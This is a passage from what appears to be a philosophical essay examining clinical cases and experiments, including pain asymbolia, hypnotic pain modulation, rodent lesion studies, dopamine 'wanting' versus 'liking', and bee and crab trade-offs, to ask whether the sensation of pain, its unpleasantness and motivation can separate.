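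Whether we call the experience "pain" also matters less for separability. Griffith and Kind accept that the patients can distinguish sharp from burning or dull stimuli and that they don't avoid these stimuli as people normally do. So the patients have some sensation without the usual aversion. But anyone who puts a hand in warm water also has a sensation without aversion. The patients would be interesting if they kept the quality that makes a burn feel like a burn, but the reports leave that uncertain.

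Griffith and Kind conclude that pain asymbolia is probably a symptom with several causes, like muteness, which can result from damage to the brain or to the larynx. Klein and Duval find a similar view in late nineteenth-century French psychiatry, where indifference to pain was one symptom among many in severe melancholy. German-speaking neurologists instead looked for a specific deficit caused by a specific lesion, and Schilder and Stengel followed that tradition in choosing the word "asymbolia". Schilder later wrote that one might speak of an asymbolia for danger.

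### Morphine and depersonalisation

If many conditions can produce indifference to pain, we should look for it beyond the handful of asymbolia reports. Before Grahek's book, philosophers usually cited morphine. Patients given a large dose sometimes say that the pain is still there but that they no longer mind it, and doctors apparently hear this often in emergency rooms. This would be a separation within one episode, since the patients minded the same pain an hour earlier and will mind it again when the drug wears off. However, people on that much morphine are less reliable judges of subtle differences in their own experience.

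People who had a lobotomy for chronic pain said that the pain no longer bothered them, but they still winced and pulled away from a pinprick. Bain suggests that the operation removed their anxiety about the pain and left its unpleasantness intact. Morphine patients who say they don't mind their pain might also mean that it is still unpleasant but no longer makes them anxious.

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their own bodies, thoughts or feelings. By some estimates, up to 70 percent of people have at least one such episode in their lives, though probably few of those episodes involve significant pain. The French psychologist Pierre Janet had a patient who described "a pain that did not reach the soul" and said that the surface of her skin seemed miles from her brain. In 1907 Paul Sollier described a woman whose sense of touch was intact but who said that a prick felt as if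 it were happening to someone else.

These reports are more numerous than the asymbolia cases but less clear-cut. Janet's patient also said that her arm felt like withdrawing, so she may have kept the motivational aversion and lost some of the felt aversion. Klein's account implies nearly the reverse about people with asymbolia. She also said she didn't know whether she was suffering. The reports make it fairly likely that a recognisable pain can become much less unpleasant, but they don't show that the unpleasantness ever disappears completely.

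### Unpleasantness without a pain sensation

Grahek wanted asymbolia to be one half of a double dissociation. For the other half he relied on a single patient, a 57-year-old man examined by Ploner and two colleagues (1999). The man had lost feeling in his left hand and arm after a stroke in the right side of his brain damaged the cortex that normally processes bodily sensation.

The researchers warmed small spots on his skin with a laser. When the pulses on his left hand were strong enough, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and said he wanted to avoid it. He could not say what it was like, and he rejected every word on a list that included "hot", "burning", "touch" and "slight pain".

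If he felt something bad and nothing else, unpleasantness can exist without any sensory quality. But many readers of the case suspect that he had a vague, badly localised pain, since he could at least tell that the feeling was in his arm. People with a stomach ache often can't say exactly where it is or choose between "burning" and "cramping", and we don't conclude that they feel only unpleasantness. The best evidence against this reading is that he rejected the description "slight pain", though that may mean only that the feeling was unlike any pain he had had before the stroke.

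At best, this patient had lost the sensation of pain in one arm but still felt its unpleasantness there. He still had normal sensation on his right side, and could compare the new feeling with a lifetime of earlier pains. The evidence for a double dissociation is suggestive but weak, because it rests on one disputed case of unpleasantness without the sensation of pain and several disputed cases of the reverse.

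Another patient casts doubt on the usual explanation of asymbolia. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a man who had lost most of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of his brain. Many neuroscientists had thought that these regions make pain unpleasant, but the man still found pain unpleasant, sometimes excessively so. His own reports, facial expressions, voice, withdrawal and bodily reactions all indicated this.

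It is puzzling that Berthier's patients, who had damage to only one insula, would lose something that this man kept without either. Perhaps his brain had compensated for the damage. *Lesion studies of human emotion and feeling* (2013), a review, lists such compensation as a topic of current research. Or perhaps asymbolia results from damage to nearby tissue, or from a damaged insula interfering with regions that would work better without it. This man's case weakens the argument that sensation and unpleasantness must be separable because they are located in different parts of the brain. It isn't evidence that they are inseparable, since he had both.

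*Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (2013) describes another patient who had lost both insulas after a herpes infection of the brain. His bodily feelings and emotions also persisted.

### S.M. and the fear of snakes

A rare genetic disease destroyed both of S.M.'s amygdalas, brain structures that are important for fear. For years she told researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Justin Feinstein and colleagues describe taking her to an exotic pet shop. She held a snake for several minutes, asked repeatedly whether she could touch the larger and more dangerous ones, and reported very little fear. A haunted house and horror films didn't frighten her either, though other films could make her feel other emotions.

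In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues reported that she could still feel fear. She panicked when she breathed air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating. She gestured at the mask and called for help. Two other women with the same disease also panicked, compared with three of twelve healthy participants.

S.M. has therefore lost most of her fear of outside threats but can still feel terror that begins inside her body. This is a partial separation within one individual. Like the bridge inspector, she can know that something is dangerous without fearing it.

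In the pet shop she had almost no fear, and when she did feel fear, with the mask on, she wanted it to stop, so she isn't an example of fear without aversion. Her dislike of snakes is harder to interpret. She said she hated them and then couldn't leave them alone, which might mean that she had an opinion about snakes without the aversion that usually goes with it, or that she had learned what people generally say about them.

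### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, discovered in her sixties that she felt unusually little pain. She needed almost no painkillers after a hand operation that most people find very painful. Throughout her life she had noticed burns only when she smelled them, and her badly worn hip didn't hurt. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in the British Journal of Anaesthesia that she had two genetic variants affecting FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Her anandamide levels were high, and she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

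By her own account she is also cheerful, affectionate and rather forgetful. She has presumably had her genetic variants from birth, and didn't lose her capacity for pain through an injury. That makes her better evidence than a stroke patient for which mental states someone can have without first having a great deal of pain and fear. Joy, in particular, doesn't seem to require a long history of suffering for comparison.

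Her case separates positive affect from much of negative affect, in one person and throughout her life. It doesn't separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, because she has little of either. Researchers would need to know much more about her worst days to say that she has no negative affect, since a questionnaire score of zero means only that the listed symptoms hadn't bothered her in the previous couple of weeks. If she partly resembles any of the creatures philosophers have imagined, it is one that has only good feelings, rather than a Vulcan, which has neither good feelings nor bad ones.

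### People who have lost their drive

In the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who sat for hours doing nothing. If someone asked them to do something, they did it and then stopped. They weren't paralysed, and many did well on intelligence tests. Some said their minds were blank while they sat there. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, which help to start and select actions.

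Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested such patients for *Disconnecting force from money* (2008). The patients squeezed a handgrip, and a harder squeeze earned more of the money on offer. Unlike healthy people, they didn't squeeze harder when more money was on offer, although they could vary their force when the researchers told them to. They still sweated more when the sums were larger, which suggests that some part of the system that evaluates rewards still responded to the amount.

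These patients seem to have valued the money without working for it. On the motivational theory of desire, they barely wanted it, since the amount made no difference to what they did. On Smithies's theory, they may have wanted it a great deal, provided they would have enjoyed the thought of winning it. They somewhat resemble Strawson's Weather Watchers, who have desires but no disposition to act, though unlike Weather Watchers they squeezed the grip when asked.

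In these patients, the loss of a capacity has separated evaluation from self-started action, and prompting can partly reverse this. Affect and motivation aren't cleanly separated, because many people with the condition also show flattened emotion, and sweaty skin is poor evidence of a pleasant feeling. Someone who says they feel nothing in particular about the money, but whose palms sweat slightly more at fifty euros than at one cent, might have unfelt affect, very faint affect, or nothing that should be called affect.

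### Reacting to faces that one cannot see

Damage to the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of their visual field although their eyes still work. Some of these people can guess the position or movement of things they say they can't see, an ability called blindsight. In 1999 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues showed a man known as G.Y. films of faces in the blind half of his visual field. He guessed the expressions correctly more often than he would have by chance, an ability researchers now call affective blindsight.

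In *Unseen facial and bodily expressions trigger fast emotional reactions* (2009), Marco Tamietto and colleagues recorded tiny movements in the faces of G.Y. and another patient. Happy images in the blind field activated a muscle people use for smiling, and fearful images activated one they use for frowning. Both reactions were faster than when the patients could see the images. The patients' pupils also widened more for fearful images than for happy ones.

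In these episodes, the patients took in emotional information from a face without any visual sensation of it, so perception can occur without the usual sensation. This is good evidence because the same patients could see well on the other side, and the researchers could compare the two sides within one session.

It is less clear whether the patients also had an emotion they didn't feel, because the muscle reactions fit several interpretations. The patients may have felt a slight unease without seeing what caused it. People with blindsight sometimes report a vague sense that something happened. If the patients felt nothing, the movements might express unconscious emotion of the kind Mogensen has in mind, or they might be mimicry that involves no emotion.

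### Whether anyone has lost affect altogether

None of these people is close to being a philosophical Vulcan, a conscious creature that feels no emotion, pleasure or suffering. S.M. panics, Jo Cameron enjoys herself, and people with pain asymbolia laugh while being examined. But people with depression or depersonalisation sometimes say they have lost their feelings, and a few of the older reports are striking.

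In 1905 the French psychiatrist Gabriel Revault d'Allonnes described a patient called Alexandrine, who is the nearest thing to a Vulcan in Klein and Duval's history. She said that she no longer felt any emotion about her husband or child, that she didn't feel hunger or the need to urinate, and that heat and cold no longer bothered her. She didn't respond to a pinprick over most of her body. Much of her ordinary behaviour continued, though in a conventional way, and she had no obvious problem with perception or movement.

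She was also very distressed about all this. Her heart beat faster when she was expecting a visit from her son, and d'Allonnes noted that her sensations had become harder to set off but hadn't completely disappeared. The simpler explanation is that she still had some feelings, including a painful one about losing the rest. Her report could still be right if the distress was only a judgment that something terrible had happened and the heartbeat was a reaction she couldn't feel, but d'Allonnes gives no reason to prefer this explanation.

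Jules Cotard, another French neurologist, described people with severe melancholy who said they no longer loved their children. Some even complained that they no longer suffered. This complaint is hard to interpret, but the people who made it do seem to have been bothered by the loss.

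## Experiments that change one component and measure the others

Doctors met most of these patients only after the loss, so they had to rely on the patients' memories of how things used to feel. Experimenters can measure the same person or animal before and after a change, and compare it with others they left unchanged. Most of the changes last minutes or hours, so the experiments mainly test whether components can separate within an episode.

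To show that one component changed while another stayed the same, an experimenter needs a separate measure of each. This is difficult because a measure that is too insensitive will stay the same even when the component it measures changes.

### Making pain less unpleasant by suggestion

People can rate how intense a pain is separately from how unpleasant it is, just as they can say how loud music is and how much they mind it. Rainville and colleagues (1997), in *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, tried to change the unpleasantness without changing the intensity. Hypnotised volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. When the researchers suggested that the pain would be more or less unpleasant, ratings of unpleasantness changed accordingly, but ratings of intensity did not. Activity also changed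 in the anterior cingulate cortex but stayed about the same in the primary somatosensory cortex.

To make the pain less unpleasant, the researchers told volunteers that they would still feel burning and pricking but would find it surprisingly agreeable, and that comfort would spread from the hand through the whole body. Pierre Rainville describes this wording in *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*, an online discussion of the experiments, and says that his team scanned only eight people. They chose the eight from earlier experiments partly because their ratings of unpleasantness had changed the most and their ratings of intensity the least. This was a sensible way to look for the brain regions involved, but it means that the steady intensity ratings were partly a result of how the team chose the volunteers.

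The earlier experiments are therefore better evidence about experience. They had 20 to 24 participants each, from barely hypnotisable to very hypnotisable. *Dissociation of sensory and affective dimensions of pain using hypnotic modulation* (Rainville, Carrier and colleagues, 1999) describes three of these experiments. In the first two, suggestions about unpleasantness changed how unpleasant people found the water, largely independently of how intense they found the pain. In the third, suggestions about the sensation itself, for example that the hand was going numb, changed ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness.

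So people's pain could become less unpleasant without becoming less intense, but when it became less intense, it also became somewhat less unpleasant. The natural explanation is that a pain's unpleasantness depends partly on its intensity, while its intensity depends much less on its unpleasantness. But even if how unpleasant a pain is depends partly on how intense it is, that doesn't show that unpleasantness could never occur without a sensation.

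The volunteers may have just said what the hypnotist had told them to feel. Heart rate, which is hard to fake, provides some evidence against this. In the second experiment, people's hearts sped up more when they found the water more unpleasant, but not when they found it more intense. But being told to feel comfortable may calm the heart whatever happens to the pain. The suggestion might also have added a pleasant feeling without removing the unpleasant one, as when someone eats ice cream with a sore throat. Separate ratings of pleasantness and unpleasantness could have distinguished these possibilities. Either way, the suggestions reduced the reported unpleasantness but didn't eliminate it.

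In a companion study, *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, suggestions about pain intensity changed activity in the primary somatosensory cortex of ten volunteers. The researchers call the two sets of scans a double dissociation, which is a fair description of the brain regions but not of the experiences, since unpleasantness changed in both studies. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (Rainville, 1998) reports that the suggestions about intensity changed unpleasantness ratings but had only a small, non-significant effect on the anterior cingulate. If activity there were the same thing as unpleasantness, it should have changed too. Ten people may have been too few to detect the change, but it would be unwise to use activity in this region to measure suffering.

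### What rats and mice avoid

Researchers often use conditioned place avoidance to measure how unpleasant pain is to animals such as rats, which can't rate their pain. Pulling a paw away from something hot is weak evidence of unpleasantness, because the spinal cord can produce this reflex without the brain.

A researcher puts a rat in a box with two compartments that look different, lets it wander between them, and times how long it spends in each. Then they inject its hind paw with formalin, which hurts for about an hour, and shut it in one compartment. On another day they shut it in the other compartment without formalin. When the pain has gone, they let the rat wander between the compartments again and time it as before. If it now spends less time where it was in pain, it has learned to avoid the place. This avoidance can't be a reflex, because nothing is hurting the paw during the test.

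In *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture*, rats with intact brains spent an average of 305 seconds in the pain compartment before the injection and 184 seconds afterwards, giving an avoidance score of 121 seconds. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate spent 316 seconds there before the injection and 365 afterwards. That increase could have been due to chance, but these rats clearly hadn't learned to avoid the compartment.

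Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001) had already reported this pattern in *The affective component of pain in rodents*. They destroyed neurons in the front part of the anterior cingulate in some rats and in the back part in others. Only damage to the front part reduced learned avoidance, and those rats still lifted, licked and flinched their sore paws as much as before. A later study, *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC*, used mice and a different irritant. Cingulate damage abolished the avoidance, but the mice pulled back a sore paw just as quickly.

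The damaged animals may have found the pain as unpleasant as ever but been unable to learn where it had happened. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* cites some evidence against this from an experiment in which cingulate damage stopped rats from avoiding a place where they had received formalin, but not from avoiding a place where they had received electric shocks. The rats could evidently still learn which places were bad. But shocks hurt too, so if the region makes pain unpleasant, it is odd that the rats still minded them. The region may matter only for pain that lasts.

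*The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reviews tests that depend less on memory. In one, a researcher pokes a rat's injured paw whenever the rat is in the dark half of a box and its healthy paw whenever the rat is in the light half. Rats normally prefer the dark, so a rat that moves into the light is giving up the dark to avoid the pain.

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, silenced particular neurons instead of destroying a region. They first watched individual neurons through tiny microscopes mounted on the heads of nine mice. About 24 percent of the active neurons in one part of the amygdala responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. In other mice, they used a genetic technique to label the neurons that a pinprick activated, so that a drug could later silence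 those neurons and few others.

Mice on the drug still noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws back at the usual thresholds, but they spent less time tending the paw and trying to escape (14 mice per group). The researchers also put mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Six mice given salt water soon learned to stay near the middle, while seven given the drug kept wandering into the painful zones and stayed there longer. The drugged mice were as wary as usual of exposed places and still liked sugar, so the drug hadn't made them indifferent to everything.

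These mice look a lot like people with pain asymbolia. They are better evidence in one respect, because the drug works quickly and leaves the brain little time to compensate. Such compensation might explain why the man who had lost both amygdalas, among other regions, still found pain unpleasant. However, the researchers observed only that motivational aversion had decreased, and they infer that the mice felt less unpleasantness. That inference is reasonable if mouse and human pain are alike, but a mouse that had never felt anything could also learn to keep to the middle of the track.

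### Pain circuits in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have traced these effects to smaller groups of neurons. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (Oswell, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) trained software to recognise pain-related behaviour in videos of mice while recording from the anterior cingulate. Morphine acted on neurons there whose activity tracked this behaviour. It reduced licking and escape after a nerve injury but did not change reflexes, which fits reports from some patients on morphine that they still feel their pain but don't mind it. Silencing these opioid-sensitive neurons directly with gene therapy had much the same effect.

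*Two parallel lateral hypothalamic GABAergic projections differentially modulate pain and anxiety* (Zhou, 2026) used light to switch on two pathways that start in the same part of the mouse hypothalamus. One made the mice more anxious without making them more sensitive to pain, while the other increased their sensitivity to pain but not their anxiety.

This double dissociation separates pain sensitivity from anxiety. Few people would have doubted that a mouse can be anxious without being in pain. The dispute is over whether a pain can be separated from its own unpleasantness, and another of Zhou's tests comes closer to answering that. Switching off the second pathway in mice with a nerve injury made them less sensitive to pain. If it had also made them feel better, they should have come to prefer the place where it happened, but they showed no significant preference. With only seven mice,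 though, the test could have missed a moderate preference. Switching off the first pathway in injured mice reduced both their pain sensitivity and their anxiety, so the pathways don't fully separate even those two.

Other circuits regulate both the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness. *A molecularly defined basalo-prefrontal-thalamic circuit regulates sensory and affective dimensions of pain* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in male mice that runs from the prefrontal cortex to the thalamus. A shared circuit isn't evidence that sensation and unpleasantness are inseparable, because a brain can have one circuit that controls both and others that control each separately. In contrast, *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions of trigeminal neuralgia* (Cen, 2026) claims in its title that the two depend on separate groups of neurons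 within a single part of the thalamus.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, argues that dopamine produces "wanting" rather than "liking", although neuroscientists once commonly described it as the brain's pleasure chemical. He puts both words in quotation marks because he measures these processes in animals and leaves open whether the animals are conscious of either.

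Researchers measure wanting by how much an animal eats, or how hard it works for food. They measure liking by filming its face. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. Human babies and apes make similar faces. The researchers squirt the liquid into the rat's mouth, so the rat reacts even if it wouldn't have gone to get the sugar.

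In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson reported destroying up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats, a brain region important for reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But they licked their lips at sugar and gaped at quinine as much as normal rats did. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mutant mice with about 70 percent more dopamine than normal. These mice ran faster towards a sweet reward but didn't seem to like it any more than other mice did.

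In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used an electrode to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus of rats, which made the rats eat much more. During the stimulation, the rats gaped and shook their heads more at sugar, but did not lick their lips more. If dopamine-driven eating were a response to greater pleasure, they should have licked their lips more. Smithies compares these rats with Radioman.

Researchers can increase liking too. Opioids injected into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in a rat's nucleus accumbens make the rat lick its lips more when it tastes sugar. In much of the surrounding tissue, they make the rat eat more without liking the food more.

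The conclusions of these experiments depend on whether facial expressions measure pleasure. Rats with most of the brain disconnected and babies born without most of the brain still make these expressions, which suggests that they may be reflexes. Berridge can reply that in intact animals the expressions depend on more than the chemical on the tongue. Rats that once got sick after drinking something sweet later gape at it, and rats short of salt lick their lips at salty water they would normally reject. The expressions therefore track something like the taste's current value to the animal, which makes them a decent measure of valence, but not necessarily of felt valence.

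More recently, *Wanting what hurts* describes rats that were attracted to a metal rod that gave them electric shocks. The researchers used a laser to stimulate certain neurons in the amygdala whenever the rats were near the rod. The rats kept going back to touch it, although they often flinched when they did. The laser doesn't seem to have simply stopped the shocks from hurting, because a dummy rod that came with the laser but no shock was less attractive, and the rats began to avoid the real rod almost as soon as the researchers turned the laser off. So the rats were strongly attracted to something that still seemed to hurt. An animal showing courage usually puts up with pain for the sake of something else, but the only other thing these rats could get was the laser stimulation, which the dummy rod offered without shocks.

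### Craving in people

People can say what they want and what they like, so they give better evidence about feeling. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive to drugs and to reminders of them, so craving can grow while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks. This fits what many people with addictions say about themselves, although they may also be taking the drug to escape withdrawal.

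R. J. Lamb and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 1991. Five men with a history of heroin use could press a lever 3,000 times to earn an injection. They did this for every dose of morphine in the study but did not keep pressing for a placebo, even though they reported that the placebo felt no different from one very low dose.

In 2005 Marco Leyton and colleagues used an amino acid drink to temporarily lower volunteers' dopamine, then gave them cocaine. The volunteers craved cocaine less but enjoyed it about as much as before. Andrew Evans and colleagues (2006) studied people with Parkinson's disease who take their dopamine medication compulsively. Patients who released more dopamine in response to a dose said they wanted the medication more, but they didn't say they liked it more.

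The human samples are small, but the results agree with the animal experiments about what dopamine does. They show that wanting something can be separated from enjoying it when it comes. They don't show that wanting can occur without any feeling, because a craving is usually a very noticeable feeling. Lamb's five men may be an exception, since nobody knows what they felt while pressing the lever. Most of this evidence is also compatible with Smithies's theory of desire, since someone may enjoy daydreaming about a drug that no longer gives them any pleasure.

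### Faces that nobody notices

In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger tried to produce an emotional reaction that people didn't feel. They showed students happy or angry faces for 16 milliseconds, each followed immediately by a neutral face that hid it. The students thought their task was to say whether the neutral face was male or female. Then they rated how they felt and poured themselves a fruit drink.

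Thirsty students poured and drank more after hidden happy faces than after hidden angry ones. In a second experiment, thirsty students were also willing to pay more for the drink after happy faces. But the faces didn't change how the students said they felt. Students who weren't thirsty drank about the same amount either way, so the faces seem to have changed how attractive the drink was to people who were already thirsty.

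Winkielman and Berridge think the faces caused an unconscious affective reaction. Critics can offer two other explanations. The first is that the students felt slightly better or worse, but the rating scale was too crude to detect it. A tiny change in mood might make someone pour another mouthful without making them change their rating from 5 to 6. The second is that the faces affected drinking without causing any affect. A smile may signal that it is safe to approach, and make people a little more inclined to drink what is in front of them.

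An older experiment provides some evidence against the crude-scale explanation. People usually discount a feeling if they think they know where it came from. For example, someone who has slept badly may decide that their colleagues aren't so annoying. In 1997 Winkielman, Robert Zajonc and Norbert Schwarz showed people hidden smiling or frowning faces before asking them to rate unfamiliar Chinese characters. They told some of them that background music would affect how they felt. If the faces worked by producing a faint conscious feeling, these people should have blamed the music for it, and the faces' effect on their ratings should have shrunk, but it didn't. However, people can discount only a feeling that they notice, so this is weaker evidence against feelings that are conscious but very faint.

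Researchers could test the mood scale's sensitivity directly by showing other students visible faces, or playing them short pieces of music, until they found something that changed drinking as much as the hidden faces did. If the scale detected the effect of the visible faces or music but not of the hidden faces, insensitivity would be a poor explanation. If it detected neither, the original result would provide very little evidence about unconscious affect. The test would not rule out the second explanation, that there was no affect to feel.

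### Whether measures of fear agree

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Lang treated people who were afraid of snakes. He measured their fear by what they said, how their bodies reacted, and how close they would go to a snake. The three measures agreed poorly, and treatment didn't change them all at the same speed. Lang concluded that fear involves three loosely connected systems rather than one state with three symptoms.

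Stanley Rachman and Ray Hodgson extended this idea in 1974. They distinguished between measures of fear that disagree at one time and measures that change at different rates. In the first case, someone's heart might pound while they say they are calm. In the second, a patient might pick up a spider after two weeks of treatment, stop sweating after four, and keep saying for months that spiders terrify her. They predicted that the measures would agree better when fear was intense.

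Later reviews are mixed. Heather Lench and colleagues (2011) combined 687 studies in which researchers made people happy, sad, angry or anxious, and found that changes in experience, behaviour and bodily reactions tended to occur together. Jana Campbell and Ulrike Ehlert (2012) reviewed studies in which people gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. Only about a quarter of the studies found a significant correlation between how stressed people said they were and how much of the stress hormone cortisol they produced.

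A meta-analysis of about 200 studies by Erika Siegel and colleagues (2018) suggests one reason for the disagreement. It found no consistent pattern of bodily reactions that set fear apart from other emotions. Since sweating isn't specific to fear, we shouldn't expect it to agree closely with reports of fear, even if the feeling of fear and the body's fear response always occur together.

### What noisy measures do to a correlation

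Low correlations can also come from measurement error. Suppose that the feeling of fear and the bodily fear response have a true correlation of 0.8 across people, which is very close. Suppose also that each of our measures has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in people's scores reflects real differences and the other half is noise. One person has dry skin, another slept badly, and a third never gives anything more than 7 out of 10. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed how to work out the correlation that researchers will observe:

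observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Here the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. Two things that share 64 percent of their variation (0.8 squared) therefore seem to share only 16 percent (0.4 squared). Someone who saw the 0.4 might conclude that feeling and body are largely independent, when most of that apparent independence is due to bad measurement.

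Noise can't fully explain a very low correlation. If the observed correlation were 0.1 and the reliabilities were the same, the true correlation would still be only 0.2. Researchers can estimate reliability by measuring the same people twice, so a defender of a close connection should say how noisy the measures are. Some errors instead raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to snakes. For example, someone who has had too much coffee may both sweat more and feel more nervous.

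The number of people in a study and how they were chosen also affect how closely the measures appear to agree. If all the volunteers are mildly afraid of spiders, their fear varies little, so more of the difference between their scores is noise. This could explain why measures might agree better in intense fear, as Rachman and Hodgson predicted, even if the components of mild fear are no less closely linked.

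A correlation is a poor test of whether two things can separate. People's height and weight are fairly closely correlated, but many people are short and heavy. An experiment that changes one thing without changing the other is a better test.

Noise can hide a real change, but it is much less likely to make that change look like its opposite, at least when the effect is large and other researchers have replicated it. The rats that ate more while gaping more are therefore better evidence of separation than students who drank more while reporting the same mood.

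### Training away the body's fear

Some recent experiments have reduced bodily fear responses without asking people to face what they fear. In 2018 Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues recruited 17 people who were each afraid of at least two kinds of animal, such as spiders and snakes. They picked one animal as the target and another for comparison. The researchers then used brain scans of other people looking at thousands of pictures to estimate each participant's brain activity on seeing the target animal.

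The participants then lay in a scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, using any mental effort they liked. The disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for the target animal, and a bigger disc earned them more money. They didn't know what made the disc grow or that the task had anything to do with spiders. The aim was to repeatedly pair the brain's representation of a spider with a reward, without the unpleasant experience of seeing one.

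Afterwards, pictures of the target animal made the participants sweat less and produced a smaller response in the amygdala. Responses to pictures of the comparison animal did not fall in the same way. But the participants said they were about as afraid of the target animal as before. This result fits LeDoux's distinction between the feeling of fear and the defensive response. In 2020 Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues also found that the brain activity that best predicted people's reported fear differed from the activity that best predicted how much they sweated.

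If the result is right, part of the bodily response can shrink while the feeling stays. However, 17 people is a small sample for showing that the feeling did not change. Suppose the training reduced felt fear by a substantial 0.7 standard deviations. If half the variation in people's ratings of their improvement was noise, the measured effect would be 0.5 standard deviations, and a study of 17 people would miss it about half the time.

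People may also answer such questions from their general opinion of themselves. A woman who has been afraid of spiders since childhood may say, without checking whether it is still true, that a picture of one frightens her. In 2015 Marieke Soeter and Merel Kindt gave people a single dose of propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, after a brief encounter with a tarantula. The participants soon became much more willing to approach spiders, but the fear they reported fell only months later. Either their fear took months to fade, or it faded sooner and they took months to change their opinion of themselves.

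A small clinical trial published in 2024 tried the brain training on people with diagnosed phobias. In the 18 people analysed, the amygdala again responded less to the target animal but not to the comparison animal. The trial's main outcome was this amygdala response, not felt fear. A better test would use more participants, show them a live spider, and ask how frightened they are at that moment. It would also check whether sweating fell more than reported fear, because a significant fall in sweating and a non-significant fall in reported fear may be almost the same size.

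## Other animals and AI systems that may have only some components

Nearly all the patients and volunteers had had ordinary feelings for years, unlike a kind of creature that never felt anything good or bad. Among animals, insects are the usual candidates for such a creature.

### Perceiving without minding

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, separates a perceptual side of experience, such as how a flower looks, from an evaluative side, which includes pain, pleasure and moods. A bee choosing between two flowers has to register where they are and favour more nectar over less. Every choice has both a factual and an evaluative side, and even single cells handle both in a very simple way, presumably without feeling anything. Godfrey-Smith considers the idea that processing must reach some threshold before an animal feels it. If so, an animal's perception could reach the threshold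 while its evaluation did not, or the other way round.

Insects might have perceptual experience but no pain. Flying fast between branches seems to require a detailed, constantly updated view of the world. But injured insects often behave as if they were uninjured. Eisemann and colleagues reported in 1984 that insects with a crushed foot still press it to the ground as hard as before, and that a locust kept eating while a mantis ate it.

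*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (Groening and colleagues, 2017) describes a more controlled test. Some bees had a clip pinching one leg, and others had lost a foot. Bees in pain might be expected to prefer syrup containing morphine to plain syrup, but the injured bees showed no more interest in the morphine than healthy ones did. This may be because morphine doesn't relieve pain in bees. The researchers also noted that nobody had reported prolonged grooming of an injured body part in bees, like a mammal licking a wound.

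### Bees and crabs that put up with harm

Newer experiments make it look less likely that bees are missing a component. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let 41 bumblebees choose between four feeders, which the bees could tell apart by colour. Two always held a 40 percent sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. All the feeders were at room temperature at first. The researchers then heated the two that always held 40 percent to 55 °C, which is harmful to bees.

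When all four feeders held equally strong syrup, the bees avoided the heated pair, whose share of feeding visits fell from 50 percent to 30 percent. The weaker the syrup in the unheated feeders, the more the bees fed from the heated ones.

The alternative affected the bees' choices more once the good feeders were hot. This difference is important because bees also prefer strong syrup when nothing is hot, but the evidence for it is fairly thin (p = 0.039, from 32 bees). The hot phase also always came second, when the bees had had more practice at telling which colour meant strong syrup.

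With practice, the bees less often landed on a feeder without drinking. They did so an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last. They had apparently stopped checking each feeder and were weighing remembered heat against remembered sweetness, which requires a brain and not just a reflex in the leg.

The experiment tests motivational aversion and whether a bee can weigh it against something it wants. It doesn't test whether the heat feels bad or whether the bee consciously sees the colours. Gibbons and colleagues say that their result is consistent with pain but doesn't prove it. In a later study, *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024), Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues touched bees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65 °C. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other one, a kind of behaviour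 nobody had reported by 2017.

Crabs make similar trade-offs. In 2009 Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs got out, and they were less likely to leave a shell of a species they liked. Some that got out attacked the shell, as they would in a fight over it. In *Trade-offs between avoidance of noxious electric shock and avoidance of bright light* (2024), Barr and Elwood made shore crabs choose between two harms. They put the crabs in bright light 20 times, next to a dark shelter where some of them got a shock of 6 or 12 volts each time they went in. The setup is much like the box in which a rat has to choose between bright light and a poke on its sore paw, and it also tests motivational aversion.

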